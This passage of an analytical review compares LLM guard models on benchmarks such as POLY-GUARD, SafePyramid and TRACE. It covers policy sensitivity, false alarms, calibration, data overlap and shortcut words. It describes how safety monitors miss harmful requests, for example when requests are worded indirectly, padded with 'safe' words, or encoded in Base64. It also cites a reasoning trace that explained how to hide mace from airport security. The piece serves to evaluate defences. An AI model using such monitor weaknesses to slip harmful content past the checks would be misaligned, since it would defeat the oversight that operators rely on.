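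| Tester's own policy | gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian 4.1, ShieldGemma | Artificial Analysis |
| Short instruction to a general model | gpt-oss (the models from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard) | Artificial Analysis |

The 7,232 prompts came from ToxicChat (5,083), WildGuardTest (1,699) and XSTest (450), and the three sets counted equally in the average. Artificial Analysis kept each policy unchanged across all three sets. This is fair in one sense, because a real operator can't adjust a policy to labels nobody has seen yet, but it also means the guards applied different definitions of harm to the same prompts.

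Artificial Analysis wrote a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that gives the romance request above as an example of a safe message. NVIDIA's template for Nemotron Safety Guard lists "Sexual" as an unsafe category without any exception, along with "Profanity" and "Immoral/Unethical". A guard following that list could reasonably flag the request. A benchmark has only one label for each prompt, so it would mark one guard wrong for following its own policy.

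Even the guards that ran on the tester's policies didn't get the same policy. The one for gpt-oss-safeguard contained definitions, nine kinds of violation and six worked examples. Granite Guardian got a short criterion that covers jailbreak attempts, which the longer policy doesn't mention. The comparison is useful for choosing among these setups, but it can't separate the quality of a model from the quality of its policy. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should test the ability to follow a supplied policy.

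The wording and format of a policy can greatly affect a guard's accuracy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on a system for stopping data leaks through coding assistants, compared several versions of a policy on 927 prompts with the same underlying model. Accuracy was 96.8% with the full policy in plain language, 90.7% with the same content in JSON (a structured data format), and 64.6% with a one-line instruction. Replacing the policy with irrelevant text, to control for length, gave 61.4%, so the gain came from the content of the rules. The developers were testing their own system on a narrow task, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the six-point drop from reformatting the same rules is larger than many of the gaps between guards on public leaderboards.

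### gpt-oss-safeguard under different policies

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the developer's own tests of these models. The main measure is "multi-policy accuracy" on a private test set. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3% and the 20-billion version 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for an unreleased internal OpenAI model and about 32% for the general gpt-oss models.

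These numbers look worse than they are. If a guard judges each policy correctly with probability $p$, and its errors on $k$ policies are independent, it gets all of them right with probability $p^k$. A guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score

$$0.86^5 \approx 47\%$$

OpenAI doesn't report how many policies it used, so nobody can convert its figures into accuracy on a single policy. The measure also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, which an operator would need to tell apart.

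On ToxicChat, OpenAI used a short policy adapted from its internal ones, and the larger version scored an F1 of 79.3 and the smaller 79.9. Both versions scored 82.9 on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI used its internal safety policies for that test. The dataset's labels are probably based on a similar definition of harm, which would give OpenAI an advantage that an outside operator wouldn't have.

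Outside testers have had less success. The Domyn team's 24.9% is hard to interpret because no written policy could exactly match the test's mostly automatic labels. *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe instructions to AI agents doing professional work, is a cleaner test because the researchers wrote a policy to fit the benchmark's criteria. With that policy, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% of the unsafe instructions, while Qwen3Guard, with its fixed policy, detected 10.9%. The models differ in more than their policies, but a gap of about 40 points suggests that a relevant policy helps considerably. Because the policy given to gpt-oss-safeguard matched the benchmark's criteria, disagreement about what counts as harm can explain few of the model's remaining misses.

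OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

### Poly-Guard: testing guards on rules from eight domains

Most companies have rules that aren't in any general list of harms. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has more than 100,000 test items based on such rules in social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. It tests 19 guards, 14 of which are released. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company that has no guard in the comparison.

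The team used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 real documents, including YouTube's content rules, Apple's conduct policies and guidance from bar associations. Models with weak safety training then wrote content that broke each rule. The team used another prompt to produce a harmless version of each violation with as few edits as possible.

The researchers ran the guards in their default configurations, so they apparently never saw the rules that determined the labels. The benchmark therefore measures how well a guard's usual policy covers a new domain, rather than how well the guard follows that domain's policy. The table gives recall for some of the released guards and their false-positive rates on YouTube items.

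| Guard | Streaming (YouTube, Spotify) | EU data protection law | HR (service firms) | Finance | Law | Code | Cyber-security | False positives, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 82.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 86.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 | 90.0 | 55.6 |
| WildGuard | 87.8 | 90.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 63.8 | 50.3 | 86.2 | 42.6 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 76.9 | 84.9 | 70.9 | 62.8 | 49.7 | 45.0 | 90.1 | 22.7 |
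| Llama Guard 4 | 57.7 | 3.4 | 23.7 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 29.0 | 75.9 | 13.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.6 | 24.5 | 17.7 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 7.5 | 69.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 44.1 | 52.9 | 46.4 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 45.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 34.5 | 4.6 | 23.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 22.7 | 51.9 | 9.6 |

Many of the lowest scores reflect what the developers chose to cover. ShieldGemma caught 1% of the finance violations, but Google trained it on four types of harm that don't include financial misconduct. Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the cybersecurity violations and 3% of the violations of EU data protection law. Scores also varied by subject within a single platform's rules. On Instagram's rules, the 19 guards averaged an F1 of 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. Most of these guards in their default form would enforce the identity misrepresentation rule poorly, even if they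 scored well on general benchmarks.

High recall came with more false positives. Granite Guardian 3B caught the most violations in finance and human resources, but it also flagged 56% of the harmless YouTube items. MD-Judge 2 caught nearly as many violations on streaming services and flagged 23% of the harmless YouTube items. False positive rates on ordinary traffic should be lower for all the guards, because the researchers made these harmless items close copies of violations to confuse the guards.

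The paper's conclusion that smaller guards can outperform larger ones doesn't hold up. As evidence, Kang and colleagues cite the higher average F1 of the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 (48.5, against 42.3 for the 8-billion version). But the small model flagged 44% of the violations on streaming services and 45% of the harmless YouTube items, so it did no better than chance there. When half of the items are harmful, a guard that flags items by coin toss gets an F1 of about 50. The larger model missed many violations, but it could tell harmful items from harmless ones.

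### Do guards follow the rules they receive?

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards could apply rules they were shown. The researchers, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies and asked the guards which rules the chatbot had broken. In one conversation, a startup founder wants to store families' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. The chatbot suggests cloud services, database fields and a code snippet, while repeatedly advising him to see a lawyer. According to the answer key, it breaks six of the 17 rules in the simplest policy. It doesn't break the rule against explaining how to re-identify anonymised voices, but a guard that matched rules by topic alone might flag that one too.

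The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. The middle level has about 29 rules, including exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The hardest level has about 33 rules written in the vocabulary of an invented framework, so a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the right set of violated rules.

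| Exact matches (%) | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (general model), whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, one rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

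An exact match is a stricter standard than most products need. The conversations break five to seven rules on average, and a product that only blocks violations needs the guard to detect just one of them. When the rules were independent, 82% of the violations flagged by the larger gpt-oss-safeguard or listed in the answer key appeared in both. When the rules had exceptions and conditions, that share fell to 48%, which would make the guard's explanations unreliable for a human reviewer.

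The answer key contains errors. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels, and human experts agreed with more than 90% of a sample. If 2% of the rule labels were wrong, a perfect guard would match the answer key on about 72% of the simplest policies ($0.98^{16}$) and 51% of the hardest ($0.98^{33}$). Errors at that rate would lower the best possible score, but they can't explain a score of 0.2%.

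Judging one rule at a time raised the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions and conditions from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model can evidently apply most individual rules but makes mistakes when it has to combine them. An operator could split up a long policy in the same way, but would have to run the guard about 29 times per conversation. The operator would also have to work out which exceptions and conditions belong with each rule, which the researchers had done in advance for this test.

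DynaGuard's poor results raise doubts about whether it uses the policy at all. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran guards on content that violated a rule, then deleted that rule from the policy and ran them again. The right answer was now "safe", but the 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard switched to it in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, switched in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. In another test, changing the order of the rules reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

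Li and colleagues were promoting a rival guard, and some of the content may also have violated one of the remaining rules, which would make "unsafe" the correct label. But the general model was given the same policies and did much better. The most likely explanation is that DynaGuard learned fairly fixed criteria for a violation during training. If so, the guard may keep blocking content even after an operator deletes a rule that blocks too much. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests the same ability more strictly for images, giving credit only when a guard labels the same image correctly under two conflicting policies.

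### Which low scores a better policy could raise

A better policy should help most when the guard accepts a written policy and the tester's version omitted some of the benchmark's harms or described them vaguely. Part of gpt-oss-safeguard's 24.9% may be due to such a policy. Rerunning it on the human-labelled items with several policies would show how much. Splitting up a policy with many exceptions should also help, if the operator has enough computing power.

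Editing the policy does little to change what a fixed-policy guard such as Qwen3Guard flags. If the guard misses violations of financial rules because its developer never covered those rules, the operator needs a second guard or more training data.

Other misses occur even when the policy matches the test. gpt-oss-safeguard missed half of the unsafe instructions in the SafePro benchmark with a policy written for that benchmark. Llama Guard 4 missed 31% of harmful English answers on Meta's own test under Meta's policy.

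## False alarms and the rate at which harmless requests are blocked

If Llama Guard 4 flagged more text, it could catch some of the harmful answers it misses, but it would also block more harmless ones. Harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones in most products, so most of what a guard flags can be harmless even if its false-positive rate is low.

### What a lower threshold costs

A guard's score ranks messages by how suspicious they look, and the product blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but can also block more harmless ones. How many harmless messages it blocks for each extra harmful one it catches depends on how well the guard ranks harmful messages above harmless ones, and changing the threshold can't improve that ranking.

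*ExpGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in specialised fields, reports how many harmful requests Llama Guard 3 8B caught at two false-alarm rates. It caught 35.5% of them with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, and 50.6% with it set to flag 5%. In a product that receives 100,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting would catch 151 more harmful messages and block 3,960 more harmless ones, or about 26 extra false alarms for each extra catch.

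A guard that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives the operator one fixed balance between misses and false alarms. Anyone who runs the model's weights can get a score for adjusting that balance by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two words. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) calculated such scores for nine guards in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Users of a hosted service often can't do this, because many services don't reveal those probabilities.

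Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode. *RealGuard* (2026), a paper from a rival developer, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard in both. Switching from strict to loose lowered recall, the share of harmful content caught, from 94.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, rose from 83.9% to 89.9% because false alarms fell by more than misses rose.

A default threshold can also make a guard look much worse than it is. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on a set of AI answers. The guard scored 90.9 out of 100 on a measure of ranking that averages over all thresholds, but its F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5 was only 26.2. It ranked harmful answers above harmless ones fairly well but gave most of the harmful ones scores below 0.5. A lower threshold would probably have raised its F1 a great deal.

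An operator can hold false alarms to 1% by setting a guard's threshold on a sample of harmless traffic, and still catch most harmful requests that are plainly worded. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. At that setting, four released guards flagged 74% to 89% of 647 harmful requests that stated their aim plainly, but far fewer when the same requests were worded indirectly.

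### Why most flags can be wrong

An outside study tested Qwen3Guard 8B and Llama Guard 3 8B on requests unlike those in public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard had a recall of 82.0% and a false-positive rate of 8.8%, while Llama Guard had a recall of 21.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.7%. The table applies those rates to 100,000 messages, assuming that either 1% or 7% are harmful. The 7% figure is roughly the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat.

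| Guard | Harmful messages | Caught | Missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1,000 (1%) | 820 | 180 | 8,712 | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1,000 (1%) | 218 | 782 | 2,673 | 92% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 7,000 (7%) | 5,740 | 1,260 | 8,184 | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7,000 (7%) | 1,526 | 5,474 | 2,511 | 62% |

With $b$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

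$$\text{Precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}$$

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. Llama Guard 3 raises fewer than a third as many false alarms as Qwen3Guard, but its flags are no more likely to be correct, because it also catches far fewer harmful messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, recall must be 99 times the false-positive rate for half of the flags to be correct. A guard with 82% recall could then wrongly flag only about 0.8% of harmless messages.

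If the product blocks every flagged message and the false-positive rate is 8.8%, a user who sends ten harmless messages has about a 60% chance of having at least one blocked, assuming the errors are independent. The same guard is quite useful if the product instead passes flagged messages to a slower, more accurate model. That model then checks 9,532 messages instead of 100,000, and 8.6% of them are harmful, compared with 1% of all messages.

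The measured rates may not apply to other traffic, because false-positive rates vary widely between datasets. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 5%, 7% and 24% of the harmless items in three datasets. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) report rates of 5%, 6% and 40% for one version of their own guard. Ordinary traffic is usually easier to classify than benchmark items, so it may produce fewer false alarms than the table suggests. The base rate of harmful requests is also uncertain. An internal tool for accountants probably receives far fewer of them than the public chatbot behind ToxicChat.

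Published precision figures also need adjusting for the share of requests that are harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that its developer's small input guard wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless requests, misses 9.5% of harmful ones and has a precision of 91.8%. If only 1% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 18%.

### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Some tests, such as XSTest, use harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Islam and colleagues give the example of a student asking how not to "bomb" a test at school. They report that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 80.0% of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts with a precision of 95.2%, and Llama Guard 4 caught 77.5% with a precision of 90.1%. These figures imply that Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged about 8 of the 250 safe prompts (3%) and Llama Guard 4 about 17 (7%). With so few errors, the difference between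 the guards could be partly due to chance.

Lek and colleagues ran a dozen released guards on XSTest and on PHTest, a set of machine-generated prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". They used only the PHTest prompts labelled harmless, so every flag on that set was a false alarm. The table also shows each guard's average F1 on six datasets, including XSTest, that mix harmful and harmless items.

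| Guard | Harmless PHTest prompts flagged (%) | XSTest F1 | Average F1, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0 | 41.2 | 35.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.5 | 70.8 | 35.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5.2 | 88.4 | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8 | 83.4 | 75.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 10.2 | 82.0 | 74.6 |
| NVIDIA NemoGuard 8B | 19.7 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 19.8 | 90.8 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 23.0 | 94.6 | 84.8 |
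| Granite Guardian 5B | 26.7 | 85.5 | 82.3 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1 | 79.9 | 70.1 |

The four guards with the highest average F1 in the table flagged between 19.7% and 26.7% of the harmless PHTest prompts. WildGuard had the best XSTest score but flagged 23% of the harmless PHTest prompts, so a good XSTest score doesn't show that a guard rarely flags harmless prompts. XSTest has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their guards on similar prompts.

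Lek and colleagues were promoting their own guard, which flagged 12.1% of the PHTest prompts and had a slightly higher average F1 than WildGuard. They also ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, and loose mode would presumably have flagged fewer harmless prompts. However, another rival developer found a similar pattern in *Exstill*, where Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of a set of harmless items, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%.

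Two further experiments by Lek and colleagues suggest that many false alarms come from suspicious-sounding words and phrases. In the first, they showed the guards XSTest prompts a tenth at a time. The guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, rather than rising gradually as the context became clear. In the second, they tested the guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text. IBM's guard flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, while ShieldGemma flagged none.

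Some guards also flag harmless answers because the request was unsafe. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe request and with an unsafe one. With the unsafe request, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4, and didn't change for ShieldGemma. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness by replacing the answer with a blank space. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe request, but 16% after an unsafe one.

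If the main model responds to a troubling request with a careful refusal or a helpline number, the guard may block that response, and the user sees a generic error message instead. This weakens one of the main arguments for output screening.

Artificial Analysis advises operators of consumer chat and creative tools to favour guards that rarely block harmless content, and operators of clinical or child-safety products to favour recall. This advice is reasonable when a product's harmless requests look different from its harmful ones. It works less well for clinicians and biologists, whose routine questions can closely resemble dangerous requests.

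### TRACE and the puzzle of ShieldGemma

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text can be harmful even when the answer isn't. In *TRACE*, for example, researchers asked a model how to hide mace from airport security, and it described ways to do it in its reasoning before refusing to help. The paper tested 18 guards on reasoning traces like this one, as well as on prompts and final answers.

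The researchers, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. They took the unsafe ones from S-Eval, a dataset that includes jailbreaks, and the safe ones from WildChat. Two reasoning models, and copies of them altered to stop refusing, produced 5,000 usable pairs of reasoning traces and answers. Three large language models labelled everything by majority vote. Human annotators checked 1,000 items and agreed closely with these labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

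The table gives F1 scores for some of the guards and the kind of error the researchers found more common. The last row is calculated from the shares of unsafe items.

| Guard | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Answers | More common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 | Balanced on prompts |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 | Not stated |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | Balanced on traces and answers |
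| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | Misses |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 | Misses |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 | Misses |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.5 | 63.7 | 63.4 | False alarms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 | Misses |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 57.9 | False alarms |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49.4 | 53.9 | 50.4 | False alarms |
| *Flagging everything* | 70–73 | 63 | 62 | False alarms |

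The paper gives exact error rates only for the most balanced guards. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard, from Alibaba, missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of safe ones. It had the best results on answers, missing 10.6% of unsafe ones and flagging 14.8% of safe ones, so it would block about one in seven harmless answers of this kind.

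The paper also describes a false alarm by gpt-oss-safeguard, which treated a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. Reviewers can't rely on a guard's explanation to spot such errors quickly, because the overlap between the text that guards cited as evidence and the evidence in the answer key never exceeded 15 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The paper concludes that ShieldGemma blocks too much, which contradicts most other outside results. ShieldGemma flagged 12% of harmless items in the Domyn study and 2% to 10% in PHTest. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that the 27-billion-parameter version flagged at most 6% of misinformation prompts in any of eight languages, although misinformation isn't one of the four harms Google trained it to detect.

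Differences in labels are unlikely to explain the contradiction. TRACE covers harms outside ShieldGemma's four categories, such as cybersecurity and bad financial advice, but that should cause misses rather than false alarms.

A low threshold doesn't explain the results either. It would cause more false alarms, but a guard that ranks items well should still score higher than one that flags everything, because the few items it leaves unflagged would be mostly harmless. Both ShieldGemma models score lower than that in all three columns. The 2-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 50.4 on answers and more frequent false alarms than misses, which means its recall exceeded its false-positive rate by at most about 6 points. That is barely better than guessing, yet Lek and colleagues found that the same model ranked harmful answers well.

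The most likely cause is how the researchers ran the model or read its output. ShieldGemma takes a definition of one type of harm and outputs "Yes" if the text fits it, whereas most other guards output "safe" or "unsafe". The paper doesn't give the instructions each guard received.

The results for encrypted prompts, which hide a request in a code such as Base64, also suggest a fault. The two ShieldGemma models have identical F1 scores in all nine results for these items, and the scores are exactly what both would get by flagging everything in a set of 271 items. This looks more like software that records "unsafe" by default than a guard reasonably flagging text it can't decipher, because the models would also have flagged every reasoning trace and answer. TRACE is therefore weak evidence that ShieldGemma blocks too much. Its results for Llama Guard 2 are also somewhat doubtful, because they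 are close to the baseline for flagging everything.

### Dialects and identity terms

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups of users. A guard trained mostly on insults that mention gay people, for instance, may treat the word "gay" itself as a warning sign. Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, explain that safety classifiers can learn such biases from imbalanced training data. They tested for this with datasets that repeat the same text with different identity groups named, since a fair classifier should give each version about the same score. Combining several classifiers and reweighting the training data reduced the differences with little loss of accuracy, but the classifiers they studied were not released guards.

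There is little evidence on false alarms from current guards. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four released guards with six general language models, but its example of a false alarm comes from two of the general models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard come from the same two model families, so they may share this tendency, though further training may have removed it.

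*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined four language models used as hate speech classifiers, each with a balanced accuracy above 95% on a standard test. They appeared to raise more false alarms for some groups than for others, but most of the gap disappeared when the comparison used sentences that were identical except for the group named. The rest came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which the test included for only some groups. If guard models behave similarly, mentioning an identity may cause few false alarms, but people who use reclaimed slurs among themselves could face many.

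The evidence on dialect is even less direct. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score answers during the training of a language model, were 4% less accurate on average for African American Language than for White Mainstream English. Guards are similar classifiers, so a similar bias is plausible, but its size is unknown. Outsiders could measure it fairly easily by running each guard on the same harmless messages in both dialects and comparing the false-positive rates.

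### How far to trust a guard's score

Operators may want to block only when a guard is very confident and send doubtful cases to a person. This works best if the scores are calibrated, meaning that a guard is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort decisions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

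$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of decisions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of decisions. Suppose a guard makes 600 decisions with an average confidence of 98% and gets 85% right, and makes another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 65% right. The gaps are 13 and 5 points, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 13 + 0.4 \times 5 = 9.8$ points.

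Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy, of nine guards on public datasets. The lowest average was 14.4% for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge), and they consider anything above 10% poor. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their decisions with more than 90% confidence. For such guards, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changes few decisions, so operators may need thresholds very close to 1 to reduce false alarms substantially.

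Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for Qwen3Guard 8B. Llama Guard 4 also had by far the worst log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, at 1.69 compared with 0.33 to 0.64 for the other guards. A reviewer who checked only the cases in which Llama Guard 4 was unsure would miss many of its errors.

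These figures partly reflect disagreements about what counts as harmful. A guard that confidently applies its own policy looks overconfident on a dataset labelled under a different policy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 4.4% on a set of plainly harmful requests to 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. For Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues found an ECE of 14.5% and Lek and colleagues found 7.7%, so comparisons are safer within a study than between studies.

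Liu and colleagues tried several corrections that need no retraining. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides the guard's raw scores by a constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 88%. This never changes which label scores higher, so it prevents no errors at a threshold of 0.5. It reduced Llama Guard 3's average ECE for answers only slightly, from 24.0% to 22.0%. Another method measures the guard's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. This improved calibration on requests for most guards but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

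An operator who only needs a threshold can set one on harmless traffic, as Karne did, without calibrated scores. Reading a score as a probability requires both calibrated scores and an estimate of the share of the product's messages that are harmful. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half of the items are harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that an item is harmful. In a product where 1% of messages are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 rather than even, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

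## Requests unlike those in public benchmarks

A product's traffic can differ from a benchmark in wording and subject as well as in its share of harmful messages. Most guards now handle blunt, well-known requests easily. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a report from a rival developer, lists an F1 of at least 95 for 12 of 14 guard configurations on SimpleSafetyTests, a public set that contains only plainly harmful prompts.

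A guard model's scores on public benchmarks may not predict its accuracy in a real product. The model may have been trained on the test items, it may have learned to rely on words that usually indicate the answer, or it may lack the subject knowledge needed to detect a danger.

### Overlap between training and test data

Developers collect training data from public sources in bulk, so they can easily include a benchmark by accident. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, describes one case. Before publishing results, the developers compared six public Polish benchmarks with their training data. The training data contained 899 of the 900 items in one benchmark, PL-Guard, because an earlier step had imported the test set as a training source. They excluded PL-Guard and reported results for four of the six benchmarks.

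*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* also measured how much such overlap had inflated its guard's scores. It searched the guard's training data for the prompts in Aegis 2.0, a public test set, and found that 21.3% of them overlapped, although the developers had already tried to remove that benchmark. Removing the 199 exact matches from the test set left the guard's F1 at 82.3, and removing every prompt that overlapped by half or more lowered it to 80.9. Memorised items therefore added little to this score, though the search couldn't detect translated or disguised copies.

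The same developers warn that NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3, which scores highest on Aegis 2.0 prompts in their comparison, has training data that overlaps with the test portion of Aegis 2.0. NVIDIA derived part of that training data from Aegis 2.0.

Outsiders usually can't check for overlap. According to *TRACE*, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard were all trained on in-house data. Qwen3Guard's contains 1.19 million samples. WildGuard is an exception, because anyone can download its 86,759 training examples.

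Removing exact copies solves only part of the problem, because test items from the same source as the training data tend to share its style. Fomin (2026), who works at the AI security company Zenity, measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie* with simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The data came from 18 datasets containing about 105,000 attacks and harmless texts. The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

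The classifier's AUC was 0.996 when the training and test items came from the same datasets, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin kept each dataset out of training and then tested on it. With three other language models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points. A separate classifier could identify which dataset an item came from 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was enough to get the label right. Fomin didn't retrain any released guards in this way, but their developers also train on pooled datasets, so the same shortcut could work for those guards.

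Unfamiliar data can cause false alarms as well as misses. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro team kept one small test set aside until its guard was final. On that set, the guard wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on the sets the team had used during development. The replies were all Russian role-play, so the rate would probably be lower on ordinary conversations.

### Telltale words

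Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that could serve as shortcuts in guards' training data. They scored each word $w$ by its local mutual information with a label $y$ ("safe" or "harmful"):

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(w, y)$ is how often the word occurs with the label, $p(y \mid w)$ is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label, and $p(y)$ is the label's overall share. A word gets a high score if it is common and appears mostly with one label. In WildGuard's training data, the strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". The safe examples tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands.

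The researchers then gave WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard meaningless strings of words typical of harmful prompts. Both guards generally flagged more of the strings as the number of these words grew. Adding words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful prompts made both guards miss more of them, especially NemoGuard. Its misses rose from roughly 40 to 135, while WildGuard's rose from roughly 5 to 20 (the starting figures are calculated from the guards' recall on the same benchmark).

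Shortcuts such as relying on harm-related words are hard to remove because they often lead to the right answer. When Tasawong and colleagues subtracted the estimated effect of these words from WildGuard's scores, the model's average precision rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but its recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%.

*GLiGuard* (2026), a paper by the developers of another guard, also reports false alarms caused by single words. It attributes many of the guard's other apparent errors to wrong labels in the benchmarks. That may be true, but the developers also have an interest in their guard looking accurate.

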